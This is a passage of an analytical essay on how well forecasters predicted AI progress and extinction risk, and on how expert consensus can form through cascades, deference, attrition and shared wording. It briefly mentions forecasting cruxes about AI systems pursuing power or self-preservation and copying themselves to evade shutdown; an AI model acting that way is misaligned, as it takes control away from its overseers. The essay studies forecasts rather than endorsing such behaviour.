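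Experts and superforecasters did about equally well. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median didn't clearly beat the rule that extends the trend.

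On AI the groups did differ. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
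| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But the results all came from the same surge in language models. If they amount to one surprise measured four times, the ratio is nearer 3 to 1.

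The climate questions give another reason for caution. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more of technology than the superforecasters did in both fields, so part of their lead on AI may come from a general expectation of fast progress that happened to be right for AI.

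Still, superforecasters have misjudged AI more than once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an earlier experiment, from 2021 to 2023, in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

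The institute also found that participants' accuracy had close to zero correlation with their estimates of risk by 2100, both for AI and for the other dangers, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest.

This result is a good reason not to cite anyone's overall tournament score in support of their risk estimate. It is much weaker evidence that skill at forecasting AI in particular is unrelated to risk estimates. With 169 participants, chance alone can produce correlations of up to about 0.15. Suppose people who are good at forecasting AI do tend to give higher risk estimates, with a correlation of 0.3, but a score based on 38 mixed questions has a correlation of only 0.4 with that skill. The expected correlation between scores and risk estimates would then be about 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

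### Too slow for the panels, too fast for the scenario

Later forecasts have also mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd compared forecasts with outcomes in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did over the previous 18 months. He is on the LEAP panel and scored his own forecasts along with other people's. He also argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, so he has a stake in the answer, though he reports that his own forecasts were too slow as well.

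| | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 32% (Todd, higher than most panellists) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
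| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

He attributes many of his own misses to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often guessed halfway between the faster trend and the older one. If other panellists did the same, the many forecasts that were too slow may all stem from one wrong guess about the trend.

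"Almost everyone" is also too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. The median was also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected 88%, but the best system reached 81%. Most LEAP panellists answered later than these respondents and still expected a lower FrontierMath score, even for the end of 2026. So whether forecasters underestimated progress depends a good deal on which forecasters are meant.

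The best-known forecast that was too fast came from the concerned side. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might automate programming and then become superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who had both co-written the scenario, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared how fast each measured quantity had moved with what the scenario predicted, and estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, based on newer data.

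The accuracy of individual predictions varied. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted rise. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress in the length of programming task that AI can complete was either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on which version of the prediction is used, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error and didn't match the model behind it.

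Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions. They grouped the predictions by category before averaging them, which gave a lower figure for February than the 75% they would have got by averaging the predictions individually. They thought the individual average was a worse guide. They also published a spreadsheet of the predictions and outcomes, so readers can average them differently.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would happen between August 2027 and the end of 2028. By November 2026, though, the forecasters behind the scenario thought that AI was speeding up AI research sooner than they had predicted. Being right about the direction and a third too fast is a much smaller error than most panellists made on FrontierMath. Todd had expected AI to reach 97% on it in 2030, but more than three years before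 then, AI had already reached 94%.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

So far, people who expected fast progress have forecast AI's abilities more accurately. They include many of the people most worried about extinction, but their record on abilities doesn't necessarily make them more reliable about extinction.

Some sceptics gave low estimates of the risk partly because they expected AI to progress slowly. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants in their 2023 project for the best sceptical arguments, one sceptic wrote, "AGI is much harder than experts think, and will take longer." Anyone whose estimate rested on slow progress should raise it now. The sceptics also tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly. If people have misjudged AI's abilities by assuming this, they have less reason to rely on the same assumption when judging its dangers.

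But the speed of progress is only one premise among several. If we raise Carlsmith's probability for his first premise from 65% to 100% and leave the other five alone, his total rises from 5% to 7.9%. The same change raises the total of the imaginary sceptic who doubted three of the later premises from 0.15% to 0.23%. The sceptic has then conceded everything about capabilities, but the two totals still differ by a factor of about 35.

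If powerful AI comes sooner, researchers have less time to learn how to control it and governments have less time to prepare, so the sceptic might also have to raise his figures for the later premises. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on how well societies cope with rapid change, and the benchmark forecasts provide no evidence about that.

In the 2023 project, both camps thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all mental work by 2100. They disagreed about whether such systems would have dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone and how well people would respond. How accurately each camp forecast benchmark results doesn't show which is right on any of these questions.

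How much capability forecasts should change someone's estimate of risk depends on how often the group that is better at forecasting capabilities is also better at forecasting risk, as a rough calculation shows. Someone who trusts the tournament's experts and superforecasters equally would average their medians for extinction from AI, 3% and 0.38%, and say 1.7%. Suppose she then becomes certain that the experts are better at forecasting capabilities. If the group that is better on capabilities is always better on risk too, she should move to 3%. If it is better on risk only 60% of the time, she should give the experts 60% of the weight, which takes her to 2.0%. Further benchmark results can't move her past that, because she is already certain which group forecasts capabilities better. To go higher, she would need evidence that the 60% should be higher, and the tournament's near-zero correlations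 don't provide it.

Sceptics have also argued from track record. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* thought that if the case for concern had failed to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record, this was an extremely strong sign that it wasn't good enough. The reader added that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that AI safety researchers have more to lose than superforecasters by admitting a mistake.

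Superforecasters earned their record mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved quickly. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the average question in one long-running competition was open for 214 days. They also cite a study in which experts still beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some kinds of question, though their accuracy was much lower than over periods of two years or less. Nobody knows how accurate forecasts are over 75 years. A good record on other subjects also may not carry over to the ones that matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million forecasting questions in which group forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

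The record would be more informative if it included forecasts of harm. Participants in the 2023 project did make some. The median concerned participant gave a 17% chance that an AI system would cause more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 3%. Questions about different kinds and sizes of harm would test the beliefs on which the camps differ, but even someone who answered them all perfectly could be wrong about whether a disaster would lead to extinction.

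### What became of the 2023 cruxes?

Most of the 2023 cruxes don't come due until 2030, but one may already have been resolved. That crux was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture (a famous puzzle about whole numbers), one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given a breakthrough like this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

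If that settles the question, the sceptics did better on it. Their median forecast of 20% has a Brier score of 0.64, compared with 0.81 for the concerned group's median of 10%. For anyone who uses capability forecasts to decide which camp to trust, this one counts against the concerned.

But neither camp had expected the answer to change its view of the risk much. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned camp's median estimates were 20% and about 24%, so a solution would, if anything, slightly reassure them. By the value-of-information measure, the median concerned participant expected the answer to provide 0.29% of what an oracle could, and the median sceptic expected it to provide nothing. If the participants predicted their own reactions correctly, the two camps should therefore remain about as far apart as before,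 even though the median AI researcher had not expected the achievement until about 2054.

Another crux was whether an AI system in 2030 would be more accurate than the combined forecast of ten superforecasters on 100 questions, and AI may be close to meeting it. The concerned group's median forecast was 33% and the sceptical group's was 19%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems have probably matched superforecasters on the institute's own test. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of the ten best AI forecasters with ten professionals. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance, down from 20 points in the spring of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

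The question remains open because it specifies a contest in 2030, and drawing level would not count as a win. If AI does win, the sceptics' median would rise from 0.1% to 0.2% and the concerned median from 21% to 26%. People already dispute how to describe the progress. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the institute's summary of a survey on when AI would beat superforecasters left out the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter.

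So far, the sceptics look closer to being right about whether US growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. If growth averaged 2.5% over the first three of those seven years, it would have to average about 5% over the other four to reach 4% overall. But the median participant in each camp had said the answer wouldn't change their view.

Rosenberg and colleagues planned to judge the two camps' accuracy in 2030. They leave open how far a camp that is right about AI in 2030 deserves more trust about 2100. They could find out sooner whether participants update as they said they would, because they have each participant's 2023 answers on the mathematics question and could ask all 22 for their estimates again. Participants have learned a great deal else about AI since 2023, so the researchers would also have to ask how much of any change came from the mathematics. Even then, they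 would be relying on participants' accounts of their own reasoning.

### Who moved the goalposts?

When a forecast fails, its author can save face by changing what the forecast meant. Each camp has given the other grounds for suspicion.

In November 2025, *AI 2027* added a note saying that 2027 had been its authors' most likely single year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. These claims are consistent. If someone gives superhuman AI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never, their most likely year is 2027 but their median is 2029. Readers could still fairly take a scenario named after a year as a forecast for that year. Forecasters who hold both a most likely year and a median have two chances to look right unless they say beforehand which one should be scored.

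The same group has since publicly changed its dates and explained why. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines automated coding as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Most of the reasons for the change were new measurements. For instance, Kokotajlo had thought the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 5.5 months, but now thought it was doubling every four.

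One reason, unlike the others, was a change in what Kokotajlo thought automated coding would require. He had assumed that AI would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months without AI having improved at all. He may well be right, since nobody knows what length of task is needed, but he still made the target easier to reach. The update lists this change separately, so readers who distrust it can add the six months back.

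Concerned researchers have the opposite complaint, that sceptics call a task impossible for AI and then call it unimportant once AI has done it. Todd gives an example of a sceptic calling a task impossible. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, forecast the kind of progress in mathematics that followed, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus would be moving the goalposts if he now said that mathematics had never been a good test of AI.

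The sceptics in the 2023 project said in advance that the Millennium Prize result would barely change their estimates, so giving it little weight would be consistent with what they said. Another crux was whether scientists would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI systems pursuing power or self-preservation as a step towards other goals. The median participant in each camp said this would make no difference, and one concerned participant thought such behaviour wasn't very difficult to demonstrate. The sceptics named other events that would raise their estimates about tenfold, such as AI swinging an election on its own initiative.

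A written promise to change a forecast if an event happens is useful only if both sides can agree on whether it has happened. That could be hard for the best near-term crux from 2023, which is whether evaluators will find that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown. An AI system might meet this description by starting a new copy whenever somebody stops the old one, or it might have to break into well-guarded computing centres and hide there, which is far harder. The question leaves the standard to the evaluators and, if they disagree, to a panel that tries to work out what most of them believe. A sceptic who had promised to raise his estimate of the risk to 1% could accept that an AI had done the easier version but say that he had meant something else. The organisers could prevent some of these disputes by writing a dozen imaginary test results now and asking both camps which would count.

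## How can a group come to agree without having learned anything?

Hardly any of the forecasts that researchers can score so far are about extinction, so funders and regulators often have to judge the risk by how far experts agree. Agreement is good evidence if experts reached it by studying AI. But a group can also come to agree, or seem to, because its members copy each other, trust the same few colleagues or use the same words for different beliefs, or because dissenters leave or fall silent. Most research on how this happens comes from economics, psychology and the life sciences, and only a little from AI researchers.

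### Copying whoever went first

Suppose 101 researchers must say in turn whether an AI system is dangerous or safe. Before any testing, both answers are equally likely. Each researcher has privately run a test that gives the right answer two times in three. They announce their verdicts but not their test results, and they care only about being right.

The system is safe, but Ann, who goes first, gets a misleading result and says "dangerous". Bob also gets a misleading result and says the same. Carol's test points to "safe", but she can work out that Ann's and Bob's tests both pointed the other way, and two tests outweigh one, so she says "dangerous". The fourth researcher learns nothing from Carol's answer, because she would have said "dangerous" whatever her test showed. Like her, he has only Ann's and Bob's results to weigh against his own, so he also says "dangerous" whatever his test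 shows, and so does everyone after him.

Economists call this an informational cascade. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) that perfectly rational people can fall into one. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year.

To find how often the group goes wrong, assume that a researcher whose evidence is exactly balanced follows her own test. The first two verdicts then reveal the first two test results. Both are right with probability 4/9 and both are wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they cancel out, and the third researcher starts afresh. A cascade begins as soon as such a pair agrees, so

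P(wrong cascade) = (1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 20%.

The chance that the group is wrong stays at 20% however many people join, because those who join late add no information. If all 101 people had published their results and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

The cascade is still right more often than a researcher working alone, 80% of the time against 67%, so it makes sense for each person to join it. But outsiders who see 101 experts agreeing may think they have 101 pieces of evidence, when the verdict rests on a lead of two.

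In the 1992 model, people with balanced evidence toss a coin instead of following their own test, which raises the chance of a wrong cascade to 29%. The group therefore does better when its members slightly favour their own test. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about overconfident people, who help everyone after them because their choices reveal what they saw.

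A slightly better expert can make the group less accurate if she goes first. If Ann's test is right 70% of the time, slightly more often than the others' tests, Bob should follow her even when his own test disagrees, and so should everyone else. The group is then right 70% of the time, instead of the 80% it would manage if her test were no better than theirs. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which makes it less likely that judges will simply follow a more expert colleague.

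Cascades are also fragile. If someone publishes a single test pointing to "safe", the next researcher has reason to use her own result again. A large majority that changes its mind over one modest piece of evidence may never have had much evidence.

The real-world cases come from outside AI. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites a study of patients who turned down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them, and an experiment in which traders at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistakes instead of their own information. AI researchers usually publish their tests and argue about them, which people in the simple model can't do.

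Asking for probabilities also helps. After Ann and Bob have both said "dangerous", Carol should be 67% sure of danger if her own test pointed to "safe" and 89% sure if it pointed to "dangerous". Her verdict is the same either way, but her credence reveals her result, so no cascade starts. Banerjee's model is an exception, because people in it are rewarded only for choosing exactly the right number and so copy earlier choices exactly. But forecasting scores give credit for near misses, so people rounding their answers is a bigger worry in practice.

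Researchers can't express fine degrees of belief by signing a statement, joining an AI company or dropping a research topic, so cascades are more likely in what they sign and work on than in the probabilities they write down.

### Seeing other people's numbers

People who do exchange numbers can still end up agreeing without becoming more accurate as a group. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, answered each question five times and earned money for getting close to the truth. Between rounds they saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's estimates for another two, and nothing for the other two.

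When students saw other people's answers, their own moved much closer together and they became more confident, but the group's error didn't fall significantly. When they couldn't see other people's answers, their own hardly converged.

A simple identity explains how this can happen. If errors are squared, then

error of the group's average = average error of its members − diversity,

where diversity is the variance of the members' answers. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 60 and 120. Their average is 90, so the group's squared error is 100 (an average individual error of 1,000 minus a diversity of 900). After seeing each other's guesses, they move to 85 and 95. The average is still 90 and the group's error is still 100, but now the individual error is 125 and the diversity is 25.

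Both people are closer to the truth than before, so each can honestly say that the exchange helped. But their average is no more accurate, and anyone who relies on their range is worse off because it no longer includes the truth. Lorenz and colleagues found the same tendency in their data, with the truth moving towards the edge of the groups' estimates.

However, the group's error did fall slightly, partly because of which average the students saw. Switzerland had 198 murders, and the students' first guesses had an ordinary average of 838 because a few were enormous. Their geometric mean, which is closer to a typical guess, was 174. Students who saw the ordinary average drifted upwards, which happened to be towards the truth. An AI survey that sends its members a summary could have a similar effect. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the mean estimate for extinction was about three times the median,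 so researchers shown the mean might well drift to a higher figure than those shown the median.

Lorenz and colleagues also found less harm on easier questions, and others dispute how general the result is. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites earlier research in which people became more accurate after seeing statistics or arguments from the rest of their group. The students in Zurich saw only numbers. If they had also seen reasons, those who knew little could have worked out whom to follow.

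In the two long forecasting projects on AI risk, people saw each other's estimates and reasons for months but hardly changed their own estimates. Seeing other people's estimates therefore seems to have little effect on people with settled views. It may have more effect on newcomers, who are more like students guessing at crime statistics.

### Waiting for one's own side to move

Participants in the 2023 project did expect some people to influence them, namely those who already agreed with them, whose changes of mind were each camp's best crux for 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much learning of such a change would be worth to the median participant, as a share of what an oracle could provide:

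| Who changes their mind | Value to sceptics | Value to the concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Alignment researchers | 0% | 2.43% |

Even questions that seemed to be about technology sometimes depended on what one side thought. The sceptics' second-best crux was whether a panel of top superforecasters would be more than 90% sure that a technology that could kill everyone would exist by 2100. Experts chosen by the concerned team were to judge the question about a theoretical solution to alignment.

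Moving toward your colleagues' estimates is partly sensible. Nobody can read everything about AI, and a superforecaster who sees a dozen careful colleagues raise their estimates has good reason to think they found something. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this explanation was more likely than plain deference to peers, but they left it to future work to separate the two.

Trusting each other's estimates can also become circular. Suppose two sceptics both say 0.1%, and each would go up to 1% if the other did. They might both stay at 0.1% or both move to 1%, with the same evidence about AI. This trust is only useful if someone looks at the evidence and is willing to move first.

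People who defer also risk counting the same evidence many times. Suppose Alice puts a risk at 1% and then hears that ten colleagues have become more worried. If each of them found separate evidence that doubles the odds, she should raise her estimate to 91%. If one found such evidence and the other nine copied him, she should raise it only to 2%. She can't tell which case she is in just from hearing that ten people changed their minds.

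The forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* offers a partial remedy. It recommends that people who don't have time to form their own view of when advanced AI will arrive say whose view they are using, instead of just giving a date such as 2040. It suggests the same for probabilities of catastrophe.

This advice is harder to follow than it sounds. One reader commented on that post that someone who hears a forecast with technical reasons attached may believe the reasons persuaded them, when in fact they trusted the speaker. Sam Clarke, who wrote the post, admitted to having done something like this "loads". The experiences of a couple of people don't show how common the problem is, but both were thinking carefully about AI forecasts.

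### Who leaves and who arrives

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins mainly because its opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea in the life sciences. It compared the subfields of 452 eminent scientists who had died while still active, at a median age of 61, with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

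After a scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield, while everyone else published more. In a working paper, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that non-collaborators' output rose by 8.6% on average. Much of the new work came from newcomers to the subfield, and it was unusually likely to be highly cited.

Outsiders were apparently reluctant to challenge a leading figure, and the stars don't seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals. After a star's death, fewer outsiders entered the subfield if the star's close collaborators could limit funding or publication. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars tend to stay at the top of their fields "a bit too long". A subfield can therefore look settled because the people who would question it are working on something else.

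This is good evidence about who publishes, but it doesn't show what anyone believed, and a highly cited paper isn't always right. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields that are organised differently. They mention earlier studies that found little evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than novices. Research on AI risk is young, and some of its best-known figures, such as Yudkowsky and Christiano, disagree in public, so newcomers can challenge one of them with the other's support.

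Hiring could have a larger effect. Imagine an institute with equal numbers of concerned and sceptical researchers. It hires two concerned people for every sceptic, perhaps only because interviewers like candidates who find the problem urgent. Sceptics also leave at twice the rate of concerned researchers, since they would rather work on something they think matters. The institute will eventually have four concerned researchers for every sceptic, even though nobody has changed their mind. In the same way, a university department where worrying about extinction is unfashionable could end up with four sceptics for every concerned researcher. Someone who consulted only one of them would think that the experts largely agree.

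There is little evidence on how often AI researchers come to agree without learning anything. "Blake", a sceptic in the 2023 project, complained that the concerned side spent too much time "in silos that lack ideological diversity". The concerned side could say the same of some academic departments, but neither complaint shows how common the problem is.

A field can also learn when new members replace old ones. If students compare two theories, choose the one with better evidence and then take over from professors who never accepted it, the field has learned something even though no individual has changed their mind. To tell whether this has happened, we need to know why the newcomers chose that theory. The evidence may have persuaded them, or they may have noticed which view gets people hired.

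### When critics stop replying

People can also leave a debate but stay in the field. Suppose 50 concerned and 50 sceptical researchers each write one comment a month on a forum. The concerned researchers keep commenting, but the number of sceptics who comment halves every month. After three months, about six sceptical comments appear beside 50 concerned ones, so a new reader would think that nearly 90% of the field is concerned.

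The two sides of the debate about AI risk have unequal reasons to keep writing. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% may think a tenth reply is worth writing, while someone who puts it at 0.1% would probably rather spend the time on something else. Forums devoted to the subject are therefore likely to lose their sceptics first. The opposite could happen at a machine-learning conference, where a worried researcher might keep quiet to avoid seeming eccentric.

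Some evidence of this comes from people who forecast AI. Peter McCluskey, who took part in the 2022 tournament and had mostly forgotten that smart people disagreed with him, said he had been spending a lot of time on the forum LessWrong. Damien Laird's remark about dwindling messages is weaker evidence, because he was describing a general decline, not one confined to either side.

Fatigue didn't produce false agreement in the tournament, where the organisers collected forecasts as well as comments. Someone reading only a team's messages might have taken its silence for consent, but the forecasts showed that the groups were still far apart. The organisers of the 2023 project paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week, which gave them a reason to keep arguing when they might otherwise have stopped. Ordinary online debates usually involve neither forecasts nor pay.

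### One phrase, two beliefs

Even people who keep talking may agree only on wording. In the 2023 project, a sceptic called "Gus" wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Blake objected to being left out of the "risk-concerned" camp because he considered himself concerned too. Both could have signed the same statement that the risk from AI is high as people who put it at 25%.

Such a statement can still express real agreement. Another sceptic thought that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. He and the concerned side agree that governments should act. But a minister deciding how much to spend on AI risk rather than on pandemics needs to know the probability, and the shared statement leaves out a 25-fold difference.

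Technical terms can also hide a disagreement. When participants considered the crux about published examples of AI systems pursuing power or self-preservation, Gus said he had already reviewed one paper that claimed this. "Wesley", on the concerned side, thought his own forecast was almost meaningless because it depended so much on what counted as a demonstration. By 2030 both camps may well say that AI systems have "sought power", even if one side means a contrived laboratory test and the other means a system that could resist a government.

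People can even agree on how likely an event is but disagree about what it would mean, as the two camps did over a theoretical solution to alignment.

### Can a field agree too soon?

A field might be better off with some lasting disagreement, since agreement can come about in so many bad ways. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with computer models in which scientists choose between two methods, test the one they think is better and share their results with colleagues. Communities in which everyone heard every result agreed sooner but were more likely to settle on the worse method.

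Sharing results can lead a whole group to abandon the better method. Suppose a familiar way of making AI safe works half the time and a new one works 60% of the time, though nobody knows yet that the new one is better. Three teams each try the new method ten times, and researchers drop it if it works less than half the time in the trials they know about. If the teams pool their 30 results, there is a 10% chance that bad luck makes them all give up. If they don't share, each team has a 17% chance of giving up, but the chance that all three do is only 0.5%. In most cases where a team gives up, another is still testing the better method and can later show the others that they were wrong.

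Zollman's real-world example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. It took until the 1980s for Barry Marshall and Robin Warren to show that they do.

This applies to AI risk wherever people's beliefs decide what they test. If everyone became sure that AI systems could never resist being shut down, nobody would fund tests to check. If everyone became sure that some method of control was hopeless, nobody would discover that a few changes made it work. But pursuing several views takes time, and some researchers will spend years on the wrong one. That is a serious problem if those concerned about AI risk are right that only a few years remain.

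Disagreement can also stop being useful. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) uses a similar model, except that scientists trust a result less when it comes from someone whose beliefs are far from their own. The community can then split permanently, even though everyone reports honest, unbiased results. Those who think the new method is worse stop testing it, so they hear about it only from people they distrust, and they discount what they hear. The other side keeps collecting good evidence, but it no longer persuades them.

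The simulated scientists share their evidence, as Alice and Bob should, but sharing it isn't enough. The 2023 project gives some reason to fear the same problem in the debate about AI, since the sceptics gave so little weight to alignment researchers' changes of mind. The sceptics were discounting opinions, though, and said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

Both models are much simpler than the real dispute. The scientists in them choose between two methods and see the results of each trial, but nobody can run repeated trials of extinction. The models are a better guide to narrower questions that researchers can test many times, such as whether a method of control works on current systems. A sceptic who distrusts a safety group's result on such a question can repeat the test.

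## Which tests separate convergence from attrition?

Researchers can give identical answers to a survey because they have learned the same thing or because they have merely stopped arguing. An outsider can tell which only by finding out how the agreement came about. Philosophers and sociologists have studied this problem for scientific consensus, and some of their ideas also apply to AI risk.

### When does agreement indicate knowledge?

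The philosopher Boaz Miller (2013) argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that experts' agreement is a good reason to believe a claim only if shared knowledge is the best explanation for their agreement. The experts might instead be right by luck, all be misled by something, or present a united front for reasons unrelated to the truth. In 1956, for example, leading geneticists drafted a report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences. They kept their major disagreements about safe doses out of it, because they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject and that the public couldn't cope with uncertainty.

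Miller thinks knowledge is the best explanation for experts' agreement when they share standards of evidence, several kinds of evidence seem to support their view, and they are socially diverse.

Without shared standards, people can agree on wording but mean different things by it. Miller cites a 1994 United Nations conference in Cairo, where delegates approved a document full of terms like "reproductive rights" that each could interpret differently. The two camps in the 2023 forecasting project would also have lacked shared standards even if they had happened to settle on the same number, because they disagreed about how much a theoretical argument should count.

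Using several kinds of evidence protects against a flaw in any one method, but the researchers also need to be diverse, in case they share a bias. Miller imagines that studies of several different types all find that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and then readers learn that tobacco companies funded every one. The evidence is still varied, but it is no longer a good reason to believe the conclusion. For AI risk, agreement that included company employees, academics with no stake in the companies and researchers paid by safety funders would mean more than agreement within any one of those groups.

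Diversity isn't enough, because different pressures can push different people to the same mistake. Most doctors rejected the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, partly because an eminent scientist had published against it, the stomach seemed too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies profited from long-term antacid sales. Some philosophers also doubt that diversity is necessary. According to Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Jacob Stegenga thinks that more rigorous ways of assessing evidence could serve the same purpose, and that too much diversity makes it harder for people to assess evidence in the same way.

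Miller's later book, *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, considers fields where researchers still disagree. Some linguists think children are born with a universal grammar, while others think they learn language with general abilities, and each theory has had some success. Miller concludes that neither theory is well enough justified to count as knowledge until its supporters have answered the other group's challenges. By this standard, neither camp in the dispute over AI risk can claim to know whether the risk is high or low. Governments can still act, since they often have to make decisions based on probabilities well short of knowledge.

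### Looking for agreement in citations

In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, the sociologists Shwed and Bearman (2010) looked for a way to detect consensus without asking experts to judge it. They mapped which papers in a field cite each other and used an algorithm to find clusters. They found that as a consensus forms, the divisions between clusters matter less to the network as a whole. They examined questions that scientists had settled, such as whether smoking and coffee cause cancer, and then disputes over mobile phones and vaccines.

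Modularity, a common measure of such divisions, is the share of citations that stay within clusters minus the share that would stay there if papers cited each other at random. Suppose concerned and sceptical papers each account for half the citations in a field, and 90% of citations stay within a camp. Random citation would keep 50% within a camp, so the modularity is 0.40. If the camps read and cite each other more, modularity falls.

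Modularity also falls if one camp stops publishing. Suppose the sceptics shrink to 5% of the citations but still cite their own side 90% of the time. Now 99% of all citations stay within a camp, compared with 90.5% expected at random, so the modularity is only 0.085. The field looks far more united, although the remaining sceptics are as separate as before. Anyone using the method on AI risk would therefore need to check who was still publishing.

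Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, object that the method treats critical and supportive citations alike. They suggest that the clusters are specialised subfields rather than rival camps. Shwed and Bearman (2012), in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, reply that their critics misunderstood what the clusters are for, and that separating supportive from critical citations would bring back the expert judgement the method was meant to avoid.

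The critics' worry seems serious for AI risk, where people who test models and people who study economic growth might rarely cite each other even if they agreed about everything. Modularity can also change for mundane reasons. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* examined two HIV/AIDS journals and found that modularity dropped sharply after the journals began putting discipline-like labels on their articles. Much of the argument about AI risk also takes place on forums and podcasts, which a map of journal citations would miss.

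### Testing a change of opinion

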